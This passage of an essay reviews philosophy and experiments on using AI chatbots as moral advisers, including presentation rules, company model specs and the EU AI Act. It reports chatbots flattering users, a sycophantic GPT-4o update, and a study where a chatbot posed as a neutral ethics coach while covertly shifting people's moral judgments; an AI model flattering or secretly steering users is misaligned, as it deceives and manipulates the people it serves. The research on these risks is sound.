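Sliwa offers a different reason for deferring, which does fit the laptop case. In one of her examples, an engaged couple asks a friend whether it would be fair to request more wedding money from the richer set of parents. The couple would benefit if the answer were yes, so they have reason to distrust their own judgment. The seller is in the same position, because he or she stands to gain $100 if breaking the promise is fine. More reflection might only give the seller more time to find excuses. But a chatbot that tends to take the user's side would be a poor choice of outside adviser.

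Sliwa also denies that the meat example shows anything special about morality. Informed, thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so someone who trusts one reliable friend could easily have asked another and come away with the opposite belief. It would be just as unreasonable to trust one art expert who says a painting is a real Monet when other experts think it is a fake. Other examples seem odd because the person needed to ask at all. It is disturbing that a man would need to phone a friend to ask whether saving a drowning child is worth ruining a suit, but if he doesn't know, he is right to call.

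Hills agrees that these factors explain some of the puzzle, but says it is still disputed whether they explain all of it. Enoch defends deference but still finds it "fishy", which he traces to the emotions that usually go with moral judgments. We want the seller to care about the uncle's disappointment, not only about avoiding whatever happens to be wrong.

Sliwa's point about controversy limits Enoch's argument in the kidney case. If equally experienced colleagues would choose the other patient, the official has no good reason to trust this colleague over the others. Finding the better judge is no easier when the stakes are high, though it matters more.

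### Does an adviser need convictions?

Krügel and colleagues see no reason to use a chatbot as a moral adviser, since it has no moral convictions. Landes and colleagues similarly argue that deferring to an LLM is especially inappropriate because its output reflects statistical patterns in language rather than a commitment to truth or any other value.

A chatbot's lack of convictions is a fact about how it produces advice, and it doesn't settle how often the advice is right. People sensibly rely on thermometers, which have no commitment to truth. Enoch's argument requires only an adviser that is right more often than the person asking. So if the lack of convictions counts against deferring to a chatbot, either it makes the chatbot less reliable or people want something from an adviser besides reliability.

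One candidate is accountability. According to Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks people with moral authority show wisdom and compassion and can "stand behind their words". The official's colleague can explain the recommendation to a review board and share the blame if it was careless. A chatbot can produce an explanation but can't take the blame, though the company that runs it might. Another candidate is companionship. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT*, an opinion piece, argues that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction, and recommends asking a friend as well.

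### Can anyone check whether a chatbot is reliable?

The philosopher Sarah McGrath argues that moral experts are hard to identify because people can check an adviser's answers only by using their own moral judgment. Sliwa replies that people can't independently check their own moral judgment either, so this is no reason to prefer it to an adviser's. People can still have good reasons to trust a friend, such as sensible answers to related questions or a recommendation from someone they trust.

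A user can easily ask a chatbot related questions, but its answers may be a worse guide than a friend's. A chatbot can reverse its advice when a user rewords the question. Its developer can also replace the underlying model, so a user who found last month's answers sensible may now be asking what is in effect a different adviser.

Rewording can also help, because it allows a partial check that doesn't depend on knowing the moral truth. If a chatbot gives opposite verdicts on two wordings of the same yes/no question, only one can be right. Averaged over both wordings of a set of questions:

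highest possible share of right answers = 1 − (share of questions with opposite verdicts / 2)

A chatbot that contradicts itself on 40% of the questions can't be right more than 80% of the time, and it could be right much less often.

People who can't be sure how reliable a chatbot is could give its verdict some weight without letting it replace their own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) recommends this for expert questions in general, arguing that it keeps people thinking and so limits the loss of expertise. It also supports human oversight on grounds that don't depend on ethics, since a person may have evidence the AI lacks. The official, for example, might know something about a patient that was never entered into the system. The drawback is the risk Sliwa raises about self-interest. The extra $100 can distort the seller's judgment when they weigh the chatbot's verdict against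 their own reasons.

### One adviser for millions

Most of the philosophical debate concerns one person consulting one adviser. In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) argues that the real problem with deference lies in what people owe to each other. Communities work out together what is right, and they correct their authorities when those authorities go wrong. People who never use their own moral judgment leave that work to others.

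The problem grows when everyone consults the same source. Suppose a million people ask about the same kind of promise, and every adviser has an 80% chance of being right. If they each ask a different friend, and the friends judge independently, about 200,000 people get bad advice, but they will meet many others who disagree with it. If they all ask one chatbot that always gives the same answer, there is a 20% chance that all million get bad advice. The expected number is 200,000 in both cases, but a mistake by the chatbot misleads everyone at once, so few people are left to notice it.

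The comparison makes friends look somewhat better than they are, because people in one society share many prejudices. A developer can also correct a chatbot's mistake for everyone once somebody finds it. But Krügel and colleagues conclude that chatbots give developers "considerable power over our moral judgments", and Klenk (2019) had already observed that an artificial adviser's designers decide which values it applies.

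Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, object to the whole idea of an AI as an oracle with the right answers, because it assumes people already know many things they are still working out. If everyone in some past society had consulted an adviser built on its accepted morality, reformers would have found it harder to be heard.

### Three designs for a moral adviser

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose an adviser that applies the user's own principles. It would gather more facts than a person could, calculate consequences and rank the options by how well they fit the user's values. A user who cares about animal welfare could ask it for a suitable restaurant. For people without a worked-out moral view, the adviser could infer principles from their answers to questions. Moral experts would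 set basic filters to prevent it from recommending, for instance, killing or stealing.

In Howell's terms, this design invites derivative deference, the less troubling kind. It also reduces the developer's power, since users supply most of the values. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai object that it doesn't prompt people to question those values, and encourages them to think their moral work is done once they have entered their values. Giubilini and Savulescu expect that the advice will, at least sometimes, lead people to reconsider. A utilitarian whose adviser recommends giving away half their income might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding.

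The design helps most when people know their values but lack facts. It helps the seller less, because a principle such as "keep promises unless the cost is serious" doesn't settle whether $100 is serious, which is what the seller was asking. In the kidney case, it is unclear why the official's personal values should determine who gets the organ.

Lara and Deckers (2020) propose a Socratic adviser, which questions users and leaves the conclusion to them. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can improve people morally only if it strengthens their capacity to decide for themselves. Such an adviser might ask the seller how they would feel if the uncle had backed out for a better offer. This suits anyone worried about understanding or skill. But a seller looking for an excuse can answer every question in their own favour, and an official who must decide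 today may not have time for a dialogue. Questions can also carry verdicts, as "Are you sure you want to let your uncle down?" does. (Whether Socratic designs work in practice is a separate, empirical matter.)

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai support the Socratic design, but their argument applies to any advice that contains reasons, since people can judge reasons without trusting whoever gives them. They imagine a biologist whose colleague always jokes that her statistics are wrong. When the joke once prompts her to recheck her analysis, she finds a real mistake. Similarly, a user could learn from a chatbot's argument even if the chatbot cannot tell true claims from false ones. They call this kind of chatbot an "inspiration machine", which would offer ideas to think about rather than issue instructions to follow, as an "authority machine" would.

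This answers the worry about convictions well, but it doesn't remove the need to trust the chatbot. The seller can judge whether trust between relatives matters more than $100, but may have to take the chatbot's word for a factual premise, such as what used laptops usually sell for. The seller also can't tell from a sound argument whether the chatbot left out a better one on the other side. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai acknowledge another difficulty: people must take the adviser seriously enough to consider what it says, but not so seriously that they simply obey.

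### How each view would present the advice

Several of these philosophers were not writing about chatbots, so some of the presentations below extend their arguments.

| Main concern | Presentation it favours |
|---|---|
| Understanding (Hills) | Give the reasons before any verdict, and show how a change in the facts would change the answer |
| Character (Howell, Crisp) | Draw attention to the people affected, such as the uncle, and to what the user cares about |
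| Skill (Vallor, Lara) | Ask for the user's own answer first, and reply with questions |
| Avoiding wrongdoing (Enoch) | Give a clear verdict, with evidence of how reliable the adviser is on such questions |
| Bias and controversy (Sliwa) | Give a clear verdict where informed people agree, and say so where they don't |
| Shared moral life (Fileva) | Present rival views and encourage users to discuss them with other people |
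| The user's own values (Giubilini and Savulescu) | State the principles the advice relies on, and rank the options by them |
| Reasons without trust (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai) | Offer considerations to assess, with no appeal to the adviser's authority |

Some of these are easy to combine. A chatbot can state its principles, mention the uncle and describe the main disagreement in a few sentences. The sharpest conflict is over whether to give a verdict. A seller tempted by $100 may need a plain "keep your promise", while a seller who is trying to learn may do better without a verdict, and a chatbot often can't tell which seller is asking. Adding reasons to the verdict might not satisfy Hills either, because people in the experiments followed bare verdicts about as readily as reasoned ones.

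## Which rules for presenting moral advice have been proposed, adopted and tested?

A presentation norm is a rule about how an AI should word, label or arrange moral advice. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed several, and AI companies have adopted some, but researchers have tested very few on moral questions. Most of the relevant experiments are about food, money or shopping, and in some, a practice that sounds protective made people less careful.

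These are the main candidates, with what each should achieve:

- Name the AI as the source, so that people can decide how far to trust it.
- Give reasons with every verdict, so that people can judge the advice for themselves.
- Match the confidence of the wording to how much people really disagree, so that a contested view doesn't sound settled.
- Put the strongest case on each side, so that people hear what a one-sided reply would leave out.
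- Ask for the user's own view first, so that they think before they see an answer.
- Ask questions instead of giving a verdict, so that users reach their own conclusion.
- Decline to advise, so that the judgment stays with a person.

### Labels, reasons and confidence

Telling users that advice comes from an AI places almost no burden on them. Krügel and colleagues argued in 2023 that people should always know when they are talking to a bot, but that this isn't enough. Most later experiments support them, since a label changes people's opinion of the adviser more than it changes how much the advice influences them. A label probably helps most when people wouldn't otherwise know that an AI was involved, such as when a friend passes on a chatbot's advice as their own.

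Philosophers who worry about whether people understand moral advice want AI to give reasons with every verdict. Reasons take a little longer to read, and they help someone who later has to explain the decision. But they don't seem to protect people from a bad verdict, since Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT's advice was about as influential without its argument.

Research on other tasks suggests why. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations made people less likely to accept an AI's mistakes only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task alone. Explanations of a maze or a sum can be that easy to check, but moral arguments usually aren't, because checking whether trust matters more than $100 requires thinking through the whole question again.

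OpenAI has had a rule about expressing uncertainty since 2024. Hedging makes people rely on an AI less on factual questions, but there is no comparable result for moral judgments. The drawback of a tentative answer is that it gives people who need to decide soon less to go on. Reporting how many people hold each view would be more informative than saying "it may be", but might also push users towards the majority.

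### Putting both sides

Krügel and colleagues suggested that a chatbot should ideally give arguments on both sides of a moral question and a caveat. They also advised users to ask for alternative arguments. Tossell and colleagues, who ran the experiment with military cadets, similarly recommended presenting competing values side by side.

No experiment seems to have measured how two-sided moral advice from a chatbot affects people's judgments compared with one-sided advice. The closest evidence is mixed. If people mostly follow verdicts, a reply without one should influence them less. Consistent with this, the AI advice in Babin and Chauhan's cooperation games mostly listed considerations and had less effect than the human advice, which was more specific.

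The die-rolling experiment is more worrying because only the advice to lie had a detectable effect. If the honest and dishonest texts had the same effects together as separately, balanced advice would encourage lying. A two-sided reply could therefore do harm when the user is tempted by a side that has little to support it. Giving only the good side avoids this, but then someone has to decide which questions have two good sides.

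People seem willing to hear a case against the option their values favour. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people in the US and UK with a standard questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots matched to the participant's values.

Someone who puts family first might wonder whether to turn down a promotion to spend more time with their children. One chatbot would recommend declining because being present matters. Another would give the same advice, but because declining leaves the person free for a bigger offer later. A third would recommend accepting the promotion because the extra money is a way to care for the children.

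When participants chose which chatbot they would want to ask, 40% of their choices went to the kind that shared their values but recommended the opposite option, and about 30% went to each of the other two kinds. So people may be more willing to consider an opposing argument when it appeals to something they already care about. For example, a chatbot could tell a seller who thinks mainly about money that an uncle who trusts them is more likely to buy from them again.

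The result needs some caution because the researchers inferred from the questionnaire which option a person's values favoured, so some participants may have preferred the option that counted as opposing them. The researchers had also picked dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree. Choosing to ask a chatbot also doesn't show that a person would follow its advice. When participants considered using the same chatbots for new tasks, the preference weakened, and no chatbot was consistently the favourite. The share who wanted none of them rose from 12% for advice to 38% for letting the chatbot act on their behalf.

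Fitting arguments to the user's values could make two-sided advice fairer, but it could equally make one-sided advice more persuasive.

### Asking for the user's view first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), designers of AI tools borrowed the idea to stop people from accepting an AI's answer automatically. One version makes people decide before they see the AI's answer.

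*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested answers and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others either had to make their own choice first, which they could then revise, or had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

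These were the results for picking the right ingredient when the AI was wrong:

| How people saw the advice | Followed the AI's mistake | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 64% | 8% |
| After an obstacle | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | | 49% |

The obstacles helped on questions the AI got wrong, but people without an AI did much better on those questions than people with one. Across all the questions, the obstacles made no real difference to accuracy (57% against 56%), and both groups with an AI beat people without one (42%).

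The figures combine the three obstacles because Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among them, so the results don't show how well deciding first works by itself. The improvement was also less clear for the complete answer (the ingredient plus its replacement), where people followed the AI's mistakes 26% of the time with an obstacle and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was unsure, a simple form of the confidence rule, made no significant difference either.

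Participants rated the versions with obstacles as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5). Those who trusted the AI more also followed more of its mistakes, so developers who reject a design because users trust it less may lose one that works.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thinking, who may need the help most.

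None of these experiments was about morality, but several moral experiments had people answer before they read any advice. In the second study by Landes and colleagues, the advice still influenced people's answers. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports a similar result for older people, who judged trolley cases and then read an LLM's arguments against their answers. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version and 37% in the bridge version.

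Those percentages correspond to 21 and 24 people out of 65, so the small difference between the two cases means little. Some people would also have changed their minds if someone had just asked them again. Still, moral advice can clearly influence people who have already decided. None of these studies compared people who answered first with people who didn't, so it is unknown whether deciding first makes people less susceptible.

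The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues shows both a possible benefit and a danger of asking people for a provisional decision before the chat. The amount people stated beforehand accounted for roughly two-thirds of the variation in final donations. Committing to a figure may have helped people stick to it, although they might have changed their minds just as little without stating one.

A user who states a view before getting advice gives a sycophantic chatbot something to agree with, and most of the LLM advisers in those chats did affirm the person's plan. A seller who first has to say "I think I'll sell online" might think harder about the decision but then get worse advice. A developer could avoid this by having users write down their view where the model can't see it until it has given its advice.

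### Asking questions instead of giving a verdict

The case for a Socratic adviser is so far mostly philosophical. No published experiment appears to have compared people given Socratic moral advice with people given a verdict, either on their judgments or on how well they could explain them.

Researchers could adapt the design of *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), which concerns public policy. One group talks for seven minutes to an LLM instructed to stay neutral, help people separate what they know from what they assume, and explore opposing views. A second group spends the same time on a written exercise with similar prompts, and a third watches an unrelated video. Everyone then discusses the policy in groups of three. The written exercise is the important comparison, because if it works as well as the chatbot, people benefit from stopping to think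 and don't need an AI for it.

Questions that seem neutral can also be used to steer people. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), the researchers instructed a chatbot to present itself as a neutral, empathetic ethics coach while trying to shift people's ratings of how immoral an event was. The chatbot was to raise low ratings and lower high ones without revealing the direction. To raise a rating, it was to use questions and comparisons to bring up matters such as foreseeable harm and neglected alternatives.

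According to the paper's title, these short conversations had lasting effects. Questions alone may not have caused them, since the chatbot could also use evidence. Still, the study shows that someone can build a persuader that closely resembles a Socratic adviser, and users would have trouble telling the two apart.

Asking people questions before giving them a verdict can have another side effect. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. For half of the participants, the chatbot asked two questions about their preferences before answering. In two of every three scenarios, the answer broke one of the requirements participants could see, for example by proposing to install a lock in two weeks when the limit was one.

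| | No questions first | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a flawed answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions felt that the chatbot understood them better, and they checked its answer less. They didn't report trusting it more in general, so a trust rating would not have shown the change.

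Part of the extra acceptance makes sense, because the chatbot had used people's preferences and its answers suited them better. People also accepted 60% of the answers whose flaw was in a part the chatbot had asked about, but only 43% of those whose flaw was elsewhere. Better fit may explain part of this gap too, because the part the chatbot hadn't asked about used a preference picked at random, which gave people another reason to want it changed. However, people also pointed out the flaw itself less often when it was in a part they had discussed (23%, against 37% when it was elsewhere), which better fit doesn't easily explain.

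Questions about preferences differ from Socratic questions, which test a person's reasoning. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that questions designed to make people reason about an LLM's answer can help them spot flawed claims. Moral advice is more worrying when a chatbot asks how close the seller is to the uncle and how badly the seller needs the money, and then gives a verdict. The seller may feel understood and accept the verdict with less thought than if the chatbot had given it straight away.

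### Declining to advise

Krügel and colleagues also proposed that chatbots should decline questions that call for a moral stance, because chatbots are not moral agents. The drawbacks are that users get no help with those questions and can find ways around a chatbot's restrictions. Declining some questions could also change how people treat the advice the chatbot does give.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested abstention in personal finance. They had 455 people make eight decisions, such as which credit card to get. Each time, participants chose an option, saw a message from an AI and could then change their choice. One group's AI always gave advice. The researchers told the other group that their AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. On two randomly chosen decisions out of the middle four, this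 AI displayed only "No advice available". Both groups received advice on the last two decisions.

These were the shares of people who switched to the AI's recommendation on those last two decisions:

| How people rated their own financial skill | AI always advised | AI was sometimes silent |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

Selective silence was associated with 15 points more acceptance among self-rated experts and 5 points less among everyone else, though the 5-point drop could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically significant (p = 0.016), but its size is uncertain because there were only 115 self-rated experts. People's actual performance on the decisions didn't predict their reaction to the silence, so their reaction seems to have depended on how good they thought they were.

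Among experts whose first choice was a poor one, those with the selective AI took its advice 61% of the time before its first silence and 67% afterwards. For those whose AI always advised, the rate fell from 57% to 41%. The silences seem to have kept experts from growing tired of the advice, but probably didn't make it more attractive than it was at the start.

Wolczynski and colleagues think the effect arises because weighing advice takes effort. Experts with the selective AI reported less mental effort (2.14 against 2.64 out of 5), while non-experts reported no difference. But in the researchers' own analysis, reduced effort accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points, so most of the effect needs another explanation. They also tested whether annoyance might explain it, since the AI that always advised sometimes told people to switch from one good option to another. They found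 no sign that people who had met more disagreement accepted less advice later.

The advice in this experiment was always sound, so greater acceptance was mostly good. It would be less welcome with a moral adviser of unknown reliability. If the result carries over to moral advice, a chatbot that refuses to discuss euthanasia could keep more influence over its self-assured users' decisions about promises. Many users may be self-assured, since most participants in the 2023 trolley experiment thought they were more ethical than the other participants.

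The AI's reason for staying silent might matter too. Participants in the finance experiment had read that the AI spoke up when it had something useful to add, which makes the advice it does give sound well chosen. A chatbot that declines because "this is your decision to make" doesn't give that impression. Earlier studies reviewed by Wolczynski and colleagues found that people mostly dislike safety refusals.

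### What companies and the law require

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company describes as its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The first version, from May 2024, already contained several of the candidate rules. Its defaults included "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind" (*Introducing the Model Spec*).

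A chatbot that gives moral verdicts can hardly keep that last rule, because a few sentences of advice are enough to change people's judgments. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi lists the rules in the February 2025 version, which include not being sycophantic, presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. OpenAI has revised the document repeatedly since.

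OpenAI says it wants its models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users in a set order of priority, even when some people would disagree with the result. One reason it gives is respect for "human autonomy and intellectual freedom". Autonomy here means the freedom to direct the AI. This freedom doesn't protect anyone's moral judgment from being swayed, because a user who asks for a verdict can get one.

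Anthropic relies less on separate rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the values that the company wants its chatbot to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It covers the company's general-access models but not some specialised ones. Anthropic's summary, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the aim as making Claude a good and wise agent that shows judgment in real decisions, including where there is moral uncertainty. The constitution also tells Claude not to be sycophantic.

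Claude's constitution includes a norm of professional reticence on contested political and social questions, as a Lawfare commentary notes. The commentary also lists people's autonomy and right to self-determination among the constitution's core values, and criticizes those values as distinctively Western. Reticence is a mild form of declining to answer, and it would affect a question about abortion but probably not one about a laptop. The constitution therefore leaves Claude to judge how to present its advice on everyday dilemmas.

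Publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules prohibited this.

Researchers have also built presentation norms into tests of models. On *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a reply about an important decision loses 8 points if it makes the decision for the user or strongly pushes one choice, 4 points if it steers the user subtly, and 2 points if it doesn't mention that the decision is up to the user. These deductions favour questions and balanced replies over verdicts. The benchmark tests whether a model follows the norm, not whether the norm helps anyone, so a model could score well while giving a user who is tempted to do something wrong a good excuse to do it.

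The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers only a small part of how AI presents moral advice. It requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act as adopted set this duty to start on 2 August 2026. Since 2 February 2025, it has also banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if the techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

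The ban clearly doesn't cover open advice about a promise to an uncle. The "neutral" coach with secret instructions is closer to what the ban covers because it concealed what it was doing, but a shift in someone's moral ratings might not count as significant harm. Neither provision requires a chatbot to give reasons, express uncertainty or mention opposing views.

### The laptop advice in four versions

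Each of these invented replies to the seller in the laptop case follows a different rule, and all would appear under the chatbot's name.

| Reply | What it invites | What it avoids |
|---|---|---|
| "Keep your promise. Your uncle is counting on the price you agreed, and his trust is worth more than $100." | Adopting the verdict without weighing the reason | Giving the seller an excuse |
| "I'd lean towards keeping your promise, though thoughtful people disagree about how much a promise should cost you. I don't know how your uncle would feel, so you could ask him." | Falling back on whatever the seller already wanted to do | A confident tone that discourages people from looking for mistakes |
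| "For keeping your promise: your uncle trusted you, and backing out could sour things between you. For selling online: $100 is real money, and he may not mind if you explain." | Using the case for selling as an excuse | Offering a verdict to copy |
| "What do you think you should do? If your uncle had promised you his laptop and then got a better offer, what would you expect of him?" | Flattery in the next reply, and a hidden push from a question that points to one answer | Offering a verdict before the seller has thought about it |

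The evidence for some of these effects is indirect. The evidence for the excuse effect comes from a task in which people rolled dice for money. The idea that people stick with their first inclination when advice is hedged is a guess, based on how hedging weakens advice about facts.

*HumanAgencyBench* would penalise the plain verdict most if it counted selling a laptop as an important decision. But for a seller who wants permission to break the promise, the plain verdict may be the most useful of the four replies, because it is the only one that neither gives any support to selling nor depends on the seller being honest with themselves.

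The seller can also undo most of these choices by typing "just tell me what to do" after reading both sides, or the questions. A chatbot that follows its user's instructions will then give a verdict, and a sycophantic one is likely to tell the seller to sell if they have mentioned that they could use the money.
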